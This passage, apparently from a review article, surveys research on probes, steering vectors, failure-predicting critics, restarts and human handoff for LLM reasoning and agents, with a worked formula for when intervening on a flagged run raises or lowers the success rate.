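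The effect was small. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 53% to between 55% and 56% at moderate strengths and fell to 47% at α = 8. For Qwen2.5-7B, it went from 60% to between 60% and 64%. Even with 200 problems, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gains may be due to chance.

Yuan and colleagues also replaced hidden states in wrong attempts with ones from right attempts at the same problem. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to 35%. When they used an even blend of the original and replacement states, it fell to zero because the output stopped making sense. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. The experiment only weakly supports this, since replacing states so crudely could break a model whatever role the signal plays. In a gentler version, which subtracted only the error direction, the 7B model improved from 33% to 47%, but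 that seems to be a gain of only two problems out of 15.

Retrying and choosing among attempts didn't help much either. Having the model revise every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points, and revising only the wrong answers would have raised it by 1 point. When the probe chose the best of 12 attempts by the smaller model, accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 attempts was right on 88% of the problems. To choose well, a probe must be good at ranking attempts at the same problem, and most probes in this field aren't.

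Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of steering in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters to combine six numbers to reach a target, writing out its search and backtracking from dead ends. A program can check after every move whether the target is still reachable, so the labels are exact. Linear probes predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the search.

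The researchers built steering vectors in three ways: from probe weights, from the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect attempts, and by directly optimizing a vector to make correct answers more likely. They then ran 256 test problems with and without steering. In the main comparison, no version fixed more than five answers. The difference of averages fixed five and broke four, the optimized vector fixed five and broke three, and the probe's direction, applied to all 22 attention heads, fixed three and broke seven. More frequent steering mostly broke more answers. The vectors changed the model's behavior, including how often it backtracked, but did not make it more accurate.

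These experiments may have steered along the wrong direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the direction that best detects a concept is usually not the one that best controls it. This weakens the conclusion from Yuan and colleagues' test, which used only the probe's direction. It matters less for Nwadike and colleagues, who also optimized a vector for steering, though their 3-million-parameter model may behave differently from a large one.

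A simpler explanation for the failures may be that the probe mainly detects that a problem is hard, and removing that information from the hidden state doesn't make the problem easier. Steering can still change related behavior. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), lowering a model's confidence after it proposed an answer made it slightly more likely to recover from a wrong one. Raising its confidence made recovery slightly less likely but helped slightly to preserve right answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

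### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Correcting an agent in words has its own risks. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read an agent's steps and predict failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. This critic doesn't use the agent's activations, but the problem they found applies to any monitor.

When the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run. The researchers tested each response with and without recalibrating the critic, which made four versions. The table shows the success rate without intervention, followed by the range across those versions.

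| Agent | HotpotQA (questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

No version improved any agent on HotpotQA or GAIA. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, there were some small gains.

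All the harm on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps of runs where the agent would have answered correctly at once. In one example, the agent correctly gave "Gweilo" as a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. After three interventions, it answered in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong. MiniMax often got stuck redoing its steps, and the share of its HotpotQA runs with no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

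The critic may have been less accurate in use than its score of 0.94 suggests. That score came from pooling 1,372 steps from runs of only 21 tasks. On HotpotQA with Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 51% when the critic triggered interventions, hardly better than the 49% from intervening equally often at random. A better critic would have had a limited benefit. The researchers estimate that undoing actions only in runs that would otherwise fail would have gained 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 7 to 11.

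### When an intervention helps

An intervention can rescue runs that would have failed and disrupt runs that would have succeeded. Whether it helps overall depends on five rates:

- f, the share of runs that fail without intervention
- D, the detection rate, or the share of those failures that set off the alarm
- R, the rescue rate, or the share of detected failures that the intervention turns into successes
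- A, the false-alarm rate, or the share of would-be successes that set off the alarm
- B, the disruption rate, or the share of those false alarms that end in failure because of the intervention

The intervention rescues f × D × R of all runs and spoils (1 − f) × A × B of them, so the change in the success rate is

gain = f × D × R − (1 − f) × A × B

It is positive when failure rate × detection rate × rescue rate exceeds success rate × false-alarm rate × disruption rate.

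An intervention that helps one agent can harm a better agent that fails less often. Suppose a monitor flags 70% of the runs that would fail and 20% of those that would succeed, and the intervention rescues 20% of the flagged failures but spoils 30% of the flagged successes. If 40 of 100 runs would fail, the monitor flags 28 of them and the intervention rescues 5.6. The monitor also flags 12 of the 60 runs that would succeed, and the intervention spoils 3.6 of those, for a net gain of 2 runs. If only 20 of the 100 would fail, the same intervention rescues 2.8 runs and spoils 4.8, for a net loss of 2. With this monitor and intervention, the break-even point is a failure rate of 30%.

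Vasudev and colleagues simplify this condition by combining D × R into one recovery rate r and A × B into one disruption rate d, so intervention helps when f > d/(r + d). They suggest estimating these rates by running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen-3-8B, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so intervention should have helped, and it did. But the agent solved only about five of the 50 tasks on each pass, so the estimate of d is very rough.

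The rescue rate R also depends on which failures the monitor detects. A probe that mainly detects hard problems will flag the failures that a retry is least likely to fix, so a value of R measured on all failures may not hold for the detected ones.

A very cautious alarm avoids disrupting runs that would have succeeded, but it catches few failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a rule-based monitor for coding agents that, at its strictest setting, raised no false alarms and caught 11.3% of failures. If 40% of runs fail and intervening rescues 20% of the failures caught, such a monitor would raise the success rate by 0.9 percentage points.

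### Restarting

A clean restart discards everything done so far, so its rescue and disruption rates both depend only on the probability p that a new attempt succeeds within the remaining budget. The restart rescues a share p of the detected failures and spoils a share 1 − p of the successes wrongly flagged as failures. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, consider an agent that succeeds half the time and a monitor that correctly identifies 90% of failures and 90% of successes. Restarting every flagged run changes the success rate by 0.5p − 0.05, which is a loss of 5 percentage points if new attempts never succeed and a gain of 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

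The same formula shows why a monitor that knows only the task is of little use for restarts. Such a monitor flags failing and successful runs of one task equally often, so D = A, and the gain becomes

A × (p − (1 − f))

If a monitor can't tell which attempts at the same task will fail, restarting helps only if a new attempt is more likely to succeed than one already under way. This can happen when an agent solves a task either quickly or not at all. Otherwise the new attempt is usually less likely to succeed because it has less budget left. Early monitors of coding agents were barely better than chance at distinguishing between attempts at the same task, with a within-task AUROC just above 0.5.

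Jain and Vedam also tested restarting runs without a monitor. They gave agents 30 model calls per task and restarted every unfinished run after 16 calls. On seven tasks from the Python library SymPy, this raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 2.3 points, but the evidence for that gain came mainly from one failed run. Across all 19 tasks tried with Luna, the effect was close to zero. On the same seven SymPy tasks, restarting lowered a DeepSeek model's success rate by 42 points, evidently because that model often needs more than 16 calls.

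A restarted run can reuse work from the stopped one. Wang and colleagues' coding monitor waits 20 steps before its first alarm. The new run starts from the original code, but the agent can apply the stopped run's edits. A note tells the agent that these edits could be right, incomplete or a step in the wrong direction. According to Jain and Vedam, this approach reduced cost and recovered more runs.

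### Waiting for the agent to recover

Agents often correct their own errors, so acting at the first sign of trouble can be a mistake. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. The recovery rate was 55% on the desktop benchmark and 33% on the web tasks, though different models did the two sets.

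These figures suggest that a monitor that intervenes at every error would often interrupt an agent that was about to fix the problem. They don't give the disruption rate directly, because an agent can recover from an error and still fail the task. Duan and colleagues therefore trained a predictor of whether an agent will recover, which is closer to what an operator needs to know than whether an error has occurred. *Sentry* (2026) similarly uses the type of failure to decide whether to intervene and which repair to try.

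When actions have lasting effects, waiting too long can make a run unrecoverable. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot monitors, looks for the last point at which a run can still be recovered. In one example, that point is step 48, and by step 56 it is too late. A later alarm can still save time, but it can't prevent the failure.

### Asking a person for help

A person can sometimes solve a problem that the model would fail on every attempt, so the rescue rate may be much higher than for a restart. A person who looks at a healthy run and leaves it alone also does no damage. The main cost is attention, and the operator pays it for every alarm, including the false ones. If each alarm costs c and a success is worth v, asking is worthwhile when

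v × (f × D × R − (1 − f) × A × B) > c × (f × D + (1 − f) × A)

The left side is the value of the extra successes, and the right side is the cost of answering all the alarms.

Suppose the monitor is the same as before, a person spends ten minutes on each alarm and rescues half of the detected failures, and no false alarm causes a run to fail.

| Failure rate | Alarms per 100 runs | Runs rescued | Minutes of attention per rescued run |
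|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 14 | 29 |
| 20% | 30 | 7 | 43 |
| 5% | 22.5 | 1.75 | 129 |

If a success is worth an hour of the person's time, asking makes sense at a failure rate of 40% or 20% but not at 5%. At 5%, more than four out of five alarms are false, and the person might reasonably start to ignore them.

When people can't review every run, the one most likely to fail isn't always the best one to review, because they may be unlikely to rescue it. Reviewing a run with a 95% chance of failing, where a person could rescue 10% of such failures, gains 0.095 successes on average. Reviewing a run with a 60% chance of failing and an 80% rescue rate gains 0.48.

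Information about difficulty is more useful for deciding when to hand off a problem than for deciding when to restart. If a probe detects that a problem is beyond the model's ability, the system can send it to a person or a stronger model before the attempt begins. The decision to involve a person also depends on the stakes. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes that a robot may retry a failed grasp by itself in simulation, but should wait for a person's confirmation if it is holding a fragile object in the real world.
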